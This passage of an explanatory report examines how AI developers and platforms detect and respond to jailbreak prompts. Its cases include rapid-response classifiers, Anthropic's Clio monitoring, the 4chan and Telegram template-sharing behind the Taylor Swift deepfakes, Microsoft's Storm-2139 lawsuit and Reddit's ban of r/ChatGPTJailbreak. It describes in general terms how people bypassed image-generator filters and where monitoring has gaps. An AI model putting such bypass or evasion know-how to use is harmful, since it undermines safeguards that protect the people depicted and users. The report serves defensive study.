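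Most of the protection depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original example, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both familiar and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% when they used the imitations. Filters that search for text patterns also worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of their effectiveness against altered ones.

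In this laboratory test, the researchers supplied the first example themselves. In practice, somebody has to find that first example before much harm occurs. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do substantial damage. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer then has time to act.

Anthropic has adopted the idea for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It can generate synthetic jailbreaks that resemble the ones it discovers and train a new classifier on them, according to *Activating ASL3 protections*. Anthropic estimates in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, while fixing a jailbreak that exposes a more basic weakness may take weeks or months. Its response depends partly on whether the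 jailbreak is public, how well it works, and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

### Faster updates in commercial use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that applies a similar method. The Chinese technology company Sangfor provides a guardrail, a classifier for its customers' chatbots. Sangfor's staff used to find each new threat, label examples and retrain the guardrail by hand. This took a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, so they could handle only three or four a month.

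In the new system, language models write about 4,000 training examples for each threat, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmless examples use the same unusual style as the jailbreak, so the guardrail learns not to block the style itself. An update now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Over two months starting in April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

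People still find the new jailbreak techniques, although Ming and colleagues present this as a system that discovers threats in live traffic. Sangfor's security team collects the techniques from customer reports, its own test attacks, research papers and security forums, because jailbreaks vary too much for software to detect them reliably. The team then supplies at least 30 examples of each technique. The 16 to 24 hours therefore probably don't include the time before anyone noticed the jailbreak, which may be the longest part of the process.

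Software plays a bigger role in finding harmful topics that the guardrail was never trained on. It turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. If that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training examples, the software sets the conversation aside as new. It then groups similar new conversations, and staff review a group once it contains 30. This minimum group size saves staff from reviewing many odd but harmless prompts, but a new kind of harmful request could succeed dozens of times before anyone looks at it.

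Other researchers try to invent new jailbreaks before attackers do. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a program that keeps generating attacks with a guardrail that trains on them. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, but this figure leaves out false alarms. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which also adapts to unseen attacks, had an F1 score of 95.8%, a measure that combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that are real. F1 therefore depends on how many harmless prompts the test contains. The self-trained detector from the JailbreaksOverTime experiment would have an F1 score of about 99.6% on its own dataset but only 67% in the example with a million prompts, so a high F1 score on a benchmark is a poor guide to performance in real traffic.

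### How Anthropic searches its own traffic

Anthropic uses classifiers to examine conversations after they have taken place, which it calls offline monitoring. These classifiers can be larger and more accurate than the ones that screen prompts in real time, because no user is waiting for the result. To learn what they miss, Anthropic planned to run them on conversations from its bug bounty program, which pays people to break its safeguards. The company knows these participants are attempting jailbreaks, so it can check how many of the successful ones the classifiers detect.

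Anthropic built Clio to find patterns across conversations, such as hundreds of accounts sending the same text, that a classifier reading one conversation at a time would miss (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which assigns each one to the group with the nearest center, recalculates the centers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A model then gives each group a title and description, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

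In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic can afford to do it often.

Because Clio compares meaning, it can group variants whose wording differs. Tamkin and colleagues write that some of the abuse they found would have evaded simpler text-matching tools. But when the summaries describe what users asked for, Clio may separate prompts that use the same exploit with different payloads. It is therefore probably better at finding a template with one purpose than a universal jailbreak.

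Clio also helped Anthropic check its other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings didn't match the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group, which involved unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and for the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Even when the classifiers missed a harmful request, the model may have refused it.

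### When many accounts send the same prompt

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic's investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated, then removed them. In another group, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation in that group broke Anthropic's rules, but the investigators again found coordinated abuse.

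Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic removed the role-play accounts because they were coordinated, not because of the sexual content, and that it generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of that kind. Hundreds of strangers who each copied a template from a forum and used it once could therefore keep their accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes coordination on a much larger scale. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One kind of prompt only asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

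Anthropic had evidence beyond the text of the prompts. In DeepSeek's case, for example, the accounts shared payment methods and sent their prompts at coordinated times. People who independently copy a template from Reddit leave no such links, so a developer may have to read the prompts closely to tell a popular template from a common request. Banning the accounts had limited effect because the companies bought access through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

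OpenAI has also found groups of accounts through similarities in their prompts. In a June 2026 case study, it describes banning a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and cartoons criticizing US technology policy. Their prompts repeatedly used terms typical of people connected with China's public security system. This shared vocabulary gave investigators another way to link the accounts, though the accounts did not necessarily share a template.

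In January 2025, Google's threat researchers reported a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreak prompts on Gemini, Google's chatbot, according to Computer Weekly. In one case, an advanced persistent threat group (a skilled and usually state-backed hacking team) copied public prompts and added basic coding instructions. Gemini supplied some simple conversion code but refused when the group asked for it in another programming language. A handful of cases is little evidence of how often less notable users try the same thing.

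### Watching forums and black markets

A developer has to know which templates are circulating publicly to recognize them in its logs. Anthropic says it monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where bad actors might operate. Its investigators compare outside information, such as industry reports and public code repositories, with data from Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic also pays outside firms to look for universal jailbreaks that work on weapons questions and to watch black markets where people sell jailbreaks. These firms also search for leaked API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. The company exempts some vetted organizations from its weapons classifiers, so anyone who stole a key from one of them could avoid those classifiers without any template.

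Security firms can reach places that an ordinary search can't. ZeroFox, for instance, says its sources include vetted social media and direct contact with threat actors through covert channels. This access matters because some groups deliberately keep their prompts off public platforms, as the users who shared the "Anarchy" prompts did in 2023.

Google also combines inside and outside sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Gemini, the group's own research, and break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. After an earlier round of findings, Google (2026) disabled the associated accounts and strengthened Gemini against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company similarly bans the accounts and then uses what it learned to improve its classifiers and policies.

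### Privacy limits and missing figures

In ordinary use, Clio hides individual users from the analysts. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and models leave personal details out of the summaries. A final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited the results for 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the remaining groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might still extract private information from a system like this.

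These protections would also hide a new template that only a few accounts had tried. So for safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff may see these results. Anthropic excludes certain customers' conversations, including those of trusted organizations whose data it has agreed not to retain.

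Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based only on a Clio group, since the group may include innocent users. Clio is also unsuited to finding rare misuse, such as a single extreme case, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove a pattern is absent.

Developers reveal much less about how well their monitoring works. Anthropic describes the kinds of sites it watches but doesn't name them, which is reasonable because members of a named site could move elsewhere. It also leaves details that could help attackers out of its report on weapons safeguards.

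The totals that developers publish mostly concern organized operations. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, but not sexual images made without consent. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. An outsider couldn't use OpenAI's total or Anthropic's cases to estimate how long a template usually circulates before a developer notices it.

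## Microsoft's image generators, 4chan and Telegram, 2023–2025

In one case, outsiders worked out how long prompts circulated before the developer reacted. Sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X in January 2024. Journalists and researchers traced them to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and to a group on the messaging app Telegram where members traded prompts for Microsoft's free image generators. 4chan users had already used one of those generators to make racist propaganda in October 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft tried a different remedy and sued a network that sold access to its AI services.

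### Racist images made with Bing

Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator in March 2023. On October 3 it gave all Bing users free access to a version that ran on DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's newest image model. By October 5, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, journalists had found 4chan users organizing a campaign that used it. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* describes a thread that recruited people to make the images and linked to a visual guide. The guide's author told readers to generate pictures, add captions that made them look like political campaign material, and post them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram.

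Bellingcat's investigation *The Folly of DALL-E* (October 6, 2023) traces how the guide spread. Users uploaded it to free file hosts several times that week, and it circulated on 4chan's politics board, /pol/, and on 8kun, a similar site. A white supremacist writer promoted it on his own website. The guide included advice on propaganda, such as making memes funny and easy to understand. In other posts on /pol/, users traded tips on getting past Microsoft's moderation. The first picture in the guide seemed to rely on a method that 404 Media had reported one day earlier. The guide's author may have learned the method from that article, or the author and 404 Media may have found it in the same place.

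Image Creator had two safeguards. One refused prompts before any image was made, apparently by checking them against a list of forbidden words, and the other examined the picture once generation had started. Bellingcat's reporters found large gaps in both. They also tried one of their test prompts on three competing generators, and none refused it. But Image Creator's pictures contained more explicit Nazi symbols, and it followed complicated descriptions better, so gaps in its safeguards did more harm.

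A Microsoft spokesperson told Bellingcat that the company was adding guardrails and filters. Microsoft also told Ars Technica that it would investigate and "take action as needed". OpenAI said that Microsoft applied its own safety measures to DALL-E 3. None of these statements included a specific fix or a date.

The campaign continued. Bellingcat had counted 254 /pol/ posts from the first days of October that mentioned Image Creator's address. Media Matters, a group that monitors right-wing media, later found that users had posted links to the generator more than 300 times since late September, drawing over 100,000 replies in total. The links averaged roughly 300 replies each, so they were probably in posts that opened threads, and the two counts can't be compared. Some images in those threads already showed Taylor Swift.

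### A warning from inside Microsoft

In early December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, found flaws in DALL-E 3 that he said let users create violent and explicit images, GeekWire reported. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft advised him to report them to OpenAI. He did, and also published a letter on LinkedIn, which he deleted after a manager told him that Microsoft's legal team had demanded its removal.

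Jones later described the Swift images as an example of the abuse he had been worried about, but that doesn't establish that anyone on 4chan used the flaw he had reported. He also said that people who made images through ChatGPT wouldn't get the same harmful results, although ChatGPT used the same model, because OpenAI and Microsoft had added different safeguards. If he was right, a template for Microsoft's generator could fail on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could learn little about such templates by watching its own traffic.

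### From 4chan to X

Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced the Swift images to a 4chan community. For weeks, its members had competed daily to find wordings that got past the filters of popular image generators, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. They wanted to make sexual images of famous women. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that users in the thread named DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator as targets. Users complimented one another's pictures and asked for the prompts behind them.

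This exchange let a successful prompt reach others right away. It also made new safeguards less likely to deter participants, because they saw restrictions as "just another obstacle", according to Graphika analyst Cristina López G. Many actresses, singers and politicians appeared in the threads more often than Swift did.

The Telegram group worked in a similar way. According to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*, which summarizes 404 Media's investigation, the group recommended Designer to its members, who often shared prompts for getting around its protections. Before the images went viral, one member had suggested a wording for Swift. 404 Media's reporters used the same kind of wording with an actress's name and got suggestive pictures of her, so it was effectively a template that could be reused with different celebrities' names.

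The dates below come from several news reports.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since the first image |
|---|---|---|
| January 6 | First sexual AI image of Swift appears in the 4chan thread | 0 |
| January 15 | A website for sexualized celebrity pictures posts the images | 9 |
| January 17 | Images appear on Telegram | 11 |
| January 18 | Images appear on X | 12 |
| January 24 | Images go viral on X | 18 |
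| January 25 | 404 Media reports the link to Telegram and 4chan | 19 |
| January 26 | Microsoft says it is investigating | 20 |
| January 28 | X confirms that it has blocked searches for Swift's name | 22 |
| January 29 | News of Microsoft's changes to Designer is out, and X lifts the search block | 23 |

The 4chan thread is the earliest known source of the images, but their route to X is less certain than the table makes it look, and there may have been more than one. 404 Media's reporters saw the images in the Telegram group only a day before they flooded X, and the earlier Telegram date may refer to other pictures from the same set. A watermark pointed to the celebrity website, so whoever posted the images on X may have taken them from there.

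The table shows that the images existed for 18 days before most people heard of them. During that time 4chan and Telegram hosted the prompts, so only they could have removed the text. 4chan's sitewide rules did not specifically prohibit sexual AI images of real adults, and Telegram took no action against the group. Microsoft would have received the prompts that members typed into Designer, but it could have learned about the competition only by reading the thread. X received the finished images without the prompts.

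### How X responded

One account's images of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X in less than a day, though reported counts differ. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports more than 27 million views in 19 hours, after which X suspended the account. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes The Verge, which reported that one post got more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. Cohen, in *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*, cites 47 million views for a single image. The reporters may have counted different posts, or the same post at different times, and view counts don't show how many people saw the images.

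The pictures kept spreading after the account was suspended, because other users had already reposted them and added new ones. In some regions, X's trending topics promoted a phrase that led people to them. Swift's fans mass-reported the accounts and flooded a hashtag with harmless pictures of her. Some fans credited the reporting with getting the images removed.

X then blocked searches for Swift's name, which an executive confirmed on Sunday, January 28, four days after the images went viral. The block hid every post about her from people who searched for her name, including posts unrelated to the images. Users could still get results by typing the name slightly differently, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024). X restored the search on Monday evening but kept at least one narrower phrase blocked.

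Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* reports that the spread of the images slowed only after the search block. The block probably helped, because it made the images harder to find for people who had only heard about them. But X had already been removing posts for days, and public curiosity may have peaked by then, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the decline the block caused.

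### Microsoft's changes to Designer

Microsoft responded in at least two steps. Platformer wrote that it blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention. It then made broader changes, which were public by January 29 and which 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* describes as additional protections. The company therefore responded between a few hours and five days after the images went viral, and about three weeks after the first image appeared on 4chan.

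Microsoft never accepted that its Designer tool had made the pictures, and told 404 Media that it had found no evidence of this. OpenAI denied that the images came from its own tools. The evidence that Designer made them is circumstantial but fairly strong, since the group recommended the tool, traded prompts for it, and had a wording for Swift that followed a pattern known to work. Microsoft could have checked its records of users' prompts, but it published nothing from them that would let outsiders judge.

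The old wordings stopped working, according to both 404 Media's tests and the users themselves. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* reports that one user complained "It's toast now" because requests for several celebrities produced generic women. If this is accurate, Microsoft had done more than add to a list of blocked phrases, and rewording a prompt would help little because the system no longer drew the celebrity's face.

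VentureBeat reported that some critics thought the changes protected celebrities but might not protect less famous people. That objection is fair, though a generator that works only from text is unlikely to be able to reproduce a private person's face. Tools that accept a photo are a greater danger to private people.

### What the groups did next

Within days, users on 4chan claimed to have found other ways around the restrictions on Bing and Designer, and members of the Telegram group were looking for other AI services to exploit. Nobody seems to have checked whether the new wordings worked, and the 4chan users had a reason to boast because they were competing. But Microsoft evidently had more to fix. Neowin reported that the company blocked further prompts in Designer in March 2024, within days of another public complaint by Jones.

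Some of the people involved eventually stopped relying on companies' generators. López G., in *Abusing Athletes*, found 4chan users running models on their own computers to make sexual images of five female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics. They shared LoRAs, small add-on files that make an image model better at depicting a particular person. Anyone who downloads one can keep making images of that person. The files spread much as templates do, but no company can see or refuse the prompts used with them.

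López G. links this move with both stricter moderation of mainstream models and better, more accessible tools. Making a LoRA takes more skill than pasting a prompt, so the stricter filters may have excluded many casual users. They also pushed the most determined users to tools that developers could not monitor. Others kept looking for services with weak safeguards. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* relates that a 404 Media reporter who had followed one Telegram community for about two years was still seeing new exploits there, now for Grok.

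### The lawsuit against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It calls their network Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online and used them to access the customers' accounts with AI services, including the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The members altered what the services would do, then resold access along with detailed instructions for producing forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities.

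Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users who made the images. Buyers therefore got working access and instructions together, without having to find a template on a forum, test it, or risk their own account. People on FlowGPT offered a similar convenience in 2023 when they packaged jailbreak prompts with models, though they did not use stolen accounts.

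Microsoft's public summary doesn't name the statutes behind the suit. It cites "various causes of action" and violations of US law, the company's Acceptable Use Policy and its Code of Conduct. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used other people's credentials to enter accounts and sold that access. That would be serious whatever prompts the buyers typed, so Microsoft did not need the court to decide whether sharing a template is unlawful.

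The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on. The court unsealed Microsoft's complaint in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). On February 27, Microsoft amended the complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its filings so that the lawsuit wouldn't spread them further.

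As soon as members learned of the case, they began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails, several apparently from members who blamed one another. One email described a Discord server, a website selling stolen Azure keys, and a proxy (a relay that passes users' requests to the AI service) with more than 3,500 users. That figure is an allegation, and the sender may have wanted to incriminate a rival, but it gives some idea of the possible scale.

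This reaction shows that members were alarmed and that some stopped trusting each other. Microsoft presents it as proof of a powerful deterrent, but it doesn't show that abuse fell, and Microsoft published no figures on stolen credentials or forbidden images from before and after the seizure. The case had reached the amended complaint when Akin Gump summarized it in March 2025. Microsoft was preparing to refer members to prosecutors in the United States and abroad, but Microsoft's account includes no arrests or final judgment.

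### What a court order can reach

The court order let Microsoft take over a website it didn't own, which no filter could have done, and the lawsuit helped it learn how the network operated. Those steps affected the supply of tools to many buyers at once. Better filtering also wouldn't have helped the customers whose credentials the network had taken, because someone could still use their accounts for requests that no filter would block.

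Another advantage of legal action is secrecy. Microsoft filed under seal and seized the website before the court unsealed the case, so members had little chance to move the site first. When a company adds a filter, users notice it with their next prompt and can start looking for a variant immediately, as the 4chan users did.

The lawsuit took longer than a filter change. Microsoft changed Designer within days of the Swift images going viral. After filing the lawsuit, it needed up to six weeks to get control of the website and between two and three months to name anyone, and it had already spent time investigating before it filed. If thousands of people are already copying a template, a court would act far too late to prevent most of the harm.

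A court order also needs specific people or property to act against. Storm-2139 had a website, paying customers and a small number of people who built and supplied the tools. The 4chan competition had none of these, because its members were anonymous, gave their prompts away and used a service that Microsoft offered to everyone for free. Microsoft could have tried to identify some of them for breaking its terms, but others would still have had the prompts. Even against Storm-2139 the order was limited, because an American court has little direct power over a defendant in Iran, and the four people Microsoft named were creators and providers, not the users who made the images.

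## Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak and the move to closed groups

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Reddit owns its forums and can close them without a court order, which Microsoft needed to take over a website that Storm-2139 relied on. The forum had about 13,500 members in 2023, when Shen and colleagues collected prompts there. By the time of the ban it had more than 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site.

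### Reddit's reasons and users' guesses

The ban surprised the forum's members, and one user on X pointed out that Reddit hadn't warned them. Reddit posted a notice on the forum's page that the community had violated Rule 8 of Reddit's content policy, which forbids breaking the site or doing "anything that interferes with normal use of Reddit". Reddit didn't explain in the notice how sharing prompts for other companies' chatbots interferes with the site.

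Some users guessed that Reddit banned the subreddit to protect its data-sharing deals with companies like OpenAI, because jailbreak prompts might spoil the data. PiunikaWeb reports this as speculation and offers no evidence for it.

Reddit cited a different rule to the magazine WIRED, which had found users trading ways to undress women in photos. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarizes WIRED's report. A Reddit spokesperson said that the site's rules prohibit "nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question", and that Reddit had banned the forum where the discussion took place. The rule on intimate media explains why Reddit would remove such a picture, but not why the notice cited Rule 8. Mwende doesn't say whether the ban came before or after WIRED contacted Reddit, so it isn't clear whether the reporters' questions led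 to it.

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, had noticed that X's new terms of service, due to take effect on January 15, 2026, would forbid jailbreaking and let X close the accounts of people who did it. GitHub was also removing repositories. PiunikaWeb saw "what looks like a coordinated effort from major platforms", but the only evidence of coordination is that these actions and Reddit's ban happened at about the same time. X's new clause forbids only attempts to override safety controls, so it wouldn't cover many of the requests people were sending to Grok that winter, which didn't have to override anything.

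### What WIRED found

WIRED examined a thread called "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy", where users exchanged prompts for getting Google's Gemini to change people's clothing in photos. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with a deepfake. Reddit's safety team removed the request and the image after WIRED alerted it. *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Drecksler, 2025) names r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the forums involved.

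The person who asked for that picture did not need a template, because a stranger made the picture for them. Banning a forum therefore removes a place to find willing helpers as well as a collection of templates.

In a few tests, WIRED's reporters used basic requests in plain English to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini deepfakes. Some of the templates on the jailbreak forum may therefore have contained no exploit. The deepfakes were also becoming more convincing, which Drecksler attributes to new image models from both companies.

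Google replied that its policies prohibit using its tools to make sexually explicit content, and that it keeps updating the tools to reflect those policies. A picture of a woman in a bikini is arguably not explicit, so it's unclear from this reply whether Google considered Gemini's output a problem.

OpenAI gave more detail, saying that earlier in 2025 it had loosened some safeguards on images of adult bodies in nonsexual situations. Its usage policy still prohibits altering someone's likeness without consent, and it said it acts against users who make explicit deepfakes, including by banning their accounts. But ChatGPT cannot tell from a photo whether the woman in it consented. If the model will put adults in swimwear, enforcing the consent rule depends mostly on OpenAI catching the user afterwards. As Mwende reports them, neither company's reply included a specific fix.

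### How many members there were to move

Nobody seems to have measured where the forum's members went. Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, but it gave no numbers.

Most of the 229,000 members probably had no reason to move, because few people who join a forum post there regularly. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened after June 2020, when Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for promoting hatred. In the 15 most popular of these, people who had commented every month for four months made up between 0.2% and 6.6% of each forum's subscribers. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak was similar, it had between 400 and 15,000 regular commenters.

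Most regular users of the forums Reddit banned in 2020 stayed on the site. Cima and colleagues followed 16,540 of them who had also commented elsewhere on Reddit, and 15.6% posted nothing in the seven months after the ban. The researchers count these people as having left, though they can't distinguish them from people who opened new accounts. If users of r/ChatGPTJailbreak behaved similarly, most people who shared prompts there are probably still on Reddit and could post in its other AI forums.

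In 14 of the 15 forums, the people who left after the 2020 ban had written comments that were more toxic on average than those of the people who stayed. In 2023, a small group of persistent accounts posted a disproportionate share of the jailbreak prompts. If the most committed jailbreakers were also the quickest to leave after r/ChatGPTJailbreak was banned, the ban may have sent the most important contributors elsewhere.

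Cima and colleagues found that those who stayed on Reddit became 6.6% less toxic on average, but the toxicity scores of 5% of users rose by more than 70%. A later analysis, *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), put the average reduction at 4.1% and found that only 16% of users became both more toxic and more active.

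These findings about tone are of little use for understanding jailbreak forums. They come from forums that Reddit banned in 2020 for hateful language, which software can score. The same software would not flag a polite post that contains a working jailbreak template.

### What happens to a community that moves

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that left Reddit for their own websites: r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, which was for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate. It compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after, using a trend line that could jump at the time of the move. It excluded the 15 days on either side of the move because activity was erratic then.

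Both communities shrank. Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and by 73% for Incels, and fewer newcomers joined.

The average member posted more on the new sites than on Reddit. To check whether the bans had energized people, the researchers matched 8,651 users of The_Donald and 286 of Incels by username. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after moving. The most active 25% posted about a quarter as much as before. The Trump supporters did become more hostile when they wrote about their usual targets, such as Democrats, while the Incels users showed no clear change.

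Losing members may hurt people who share jailbreaks less than it would hurt a political movement, which needs an audience. A few dozen people can find and refine a template that works for thousands of users. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak lost 70% of its posts in moving to Discord, the remaining 30% could still include most of the prompts that work. The drop in newcomers helps defenders more than the drop in posts, because fewer casual users come across a template.

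The_Donald also had time to prepare. Reddit quarantined it in 2019, which hid it from search results and put it behind a warning page. Its moderators then built a backup site and advertised it at the top of the forum. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak got no warning, its moderators couldn't have directed members to a new address in the same way. But people were already trading jailbreaks on several Discord servers in 2023, so some members probably had another group to go to.

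### Talk about moving

Posts about a ban are poor evidence of how many people moved because of it. Voat, a Reddit-like site with looser rules, received several waves of users after Reddit's bans. The first, in June 2015, crashed its servers, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) compared posts and comments in the matching Voat communities during the 90 days before and after three of the bans.

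| Banned forum | Voat posts and comments before | After | Share about moving before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate (2015) | 180 | 46,750 | 3.81% | 0.56% |
| GreatAwakening (2018) | 3,727 | 36,051 | 0.11% | 0.43% |
| CringeAnarchy (2019) | 369 | 2,048 | 6.33% | 0.81% |

Activity in FatPeopleHate's Voat community rose about 260-fold, while the share of posts about moving fell. The newcomers had evidently gone back to their usual subject. The small rise for GreatAwakening could be due to chance.

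Software was also bad at finding posts about moving. About four in five of the posts it flagged were about something else, and it missed 87% of the posts that were about moving. Ahmed therefore relied on a person's reading of 609 posts to estimate the percentages. None of this identifies individuals who moved.

Researchers could follow individuals from Reddit to Voat because many kept their usernames. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation actions, includes these users' posts on Reddit before a ban and on Voat afterwards. Following r/ChatGPTJailbreak's users in the same way would require a list of them and access to the Discord servers they joined. People who expect another ban also have a reason to change their usernames.

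### What survived the ban

When Reddit bans a forum, it removes everything posted there, but copies of the text often exist elsewhere. Cima and colleagues obtained comments from the forums banned in 2020 through archives shared as torrents. *The Big Ban Theory* also preserves activity from banned forums. JailbreakHub contains prompts that Shen and colleagues took from r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2023, and Piet and colleagues were still using them in 2025. Researchers need such records because they couldn't study a ban without knowing what the forum contained.

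The forum's old posts are probably its least useful part for someone who wants a jailbreak today, because developers' updates disable many older prompts. In a live forum, members share which prompts currently work and help each other when one fails. The ban ended this exchange on Reddit, at least under the forum's old name.

The ban also removed a convenient source of early warnings, since anyone at OpenAI or Google could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak without joining it. If the same people now post in a closed group, the companies have to find the group and get into it.

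OpenAI faced a simpler problem in May 2024, when Pliny published a custom version of ChatGPT called Godmode GPT. Its instructions already contained a jailbreak, so users only had to type their request. OpenAI quickly removed it for violating its policies. This disabled Godmode GPT for everyone, while Reddit's ban couldn't disable the prompts posted on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. But Pliny still had the instructions, and OpenAI had to fix the model to make them useless.

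### How much of Telegram a search can find

A closed group is a chat server, channel or forum that people can read only by invitation or after joining. Two 2026 studies of cybercrime communities help explain why such groups are hard to track, though neither is about prompts.

Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi (2026), in *TeleHunt*, built a program that looks for criminal communities on Telegram. They started it with 41 communities that people had mentioned on dark-web forums and 45 from a public index. The search then worked in four steps:

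1. The program downloaded each community's messages from the past 30 days.
2. A language model judged whether each message was about cybercrime.
3. The program collected links, usernames and forwarded posts that pointed to other communities. It kept those that appeared among mostly criminal messages.
4. It visited the new communities and began again, for up to three rounds.

In two weeks the program found 6,022 communities. It classified 3,471 of them as criminal because at least 70% of their messages were about cybercrime. Together the communities contained 172 million messages from 2.4 million users.

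Communities the search had already visited made up only 0% to 3% of the total, depending on the settings. If the program had found most of Telegram's criminal communities, new links would often have led back to them, so a great many probably remain unseen. In the searches that started from dark-web forums, repeats had begun to increase by the third round, so a longer search might have begun to run out of new communities in that part of Telegram.

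Communities also disappear quickly. Between 24% and 49% of the links and usernames did not work, and each week of age raised the odds of failure by about half. An investigator who learns of a group a month late may find that the invitation has expired.

The study is weaker evidence about strictly closed groups. At least 73% of the communities it found were public, and fewer than 4% required an administrator's approval. The program could enter a private group only if someone had posted an invitation that the program could read. It would have missed a group whose members kept quiet about it, as the people who shared the "Anarchy" prompts did in 2023.

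Ricaldi and colleagues did not look for prompts either. They sorted communities into six categories, such as fraud tools and personal data, and a channel selling jailbreaks could have ended up in several of them. Such channels may well exist. In June 2026, ZeroFox quoted a dark-web forum user who said that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. This is one person's claim, and TeleHunt gives some idea of how much searching it would take to check it.

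### Why outsiders misread the messages

Someone who gets into a closed group may still not understand its messages. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, tested how well outsiders could read messages from Discord servers connected with cybercrime. They chose 100 messages that looked hard to understand out of 1.28 million collected from 55 servers in October 2023. Most contained slang, abbreviations or code words, and 73 contained at least one term with a meaning that wasn't in Wiktionary.

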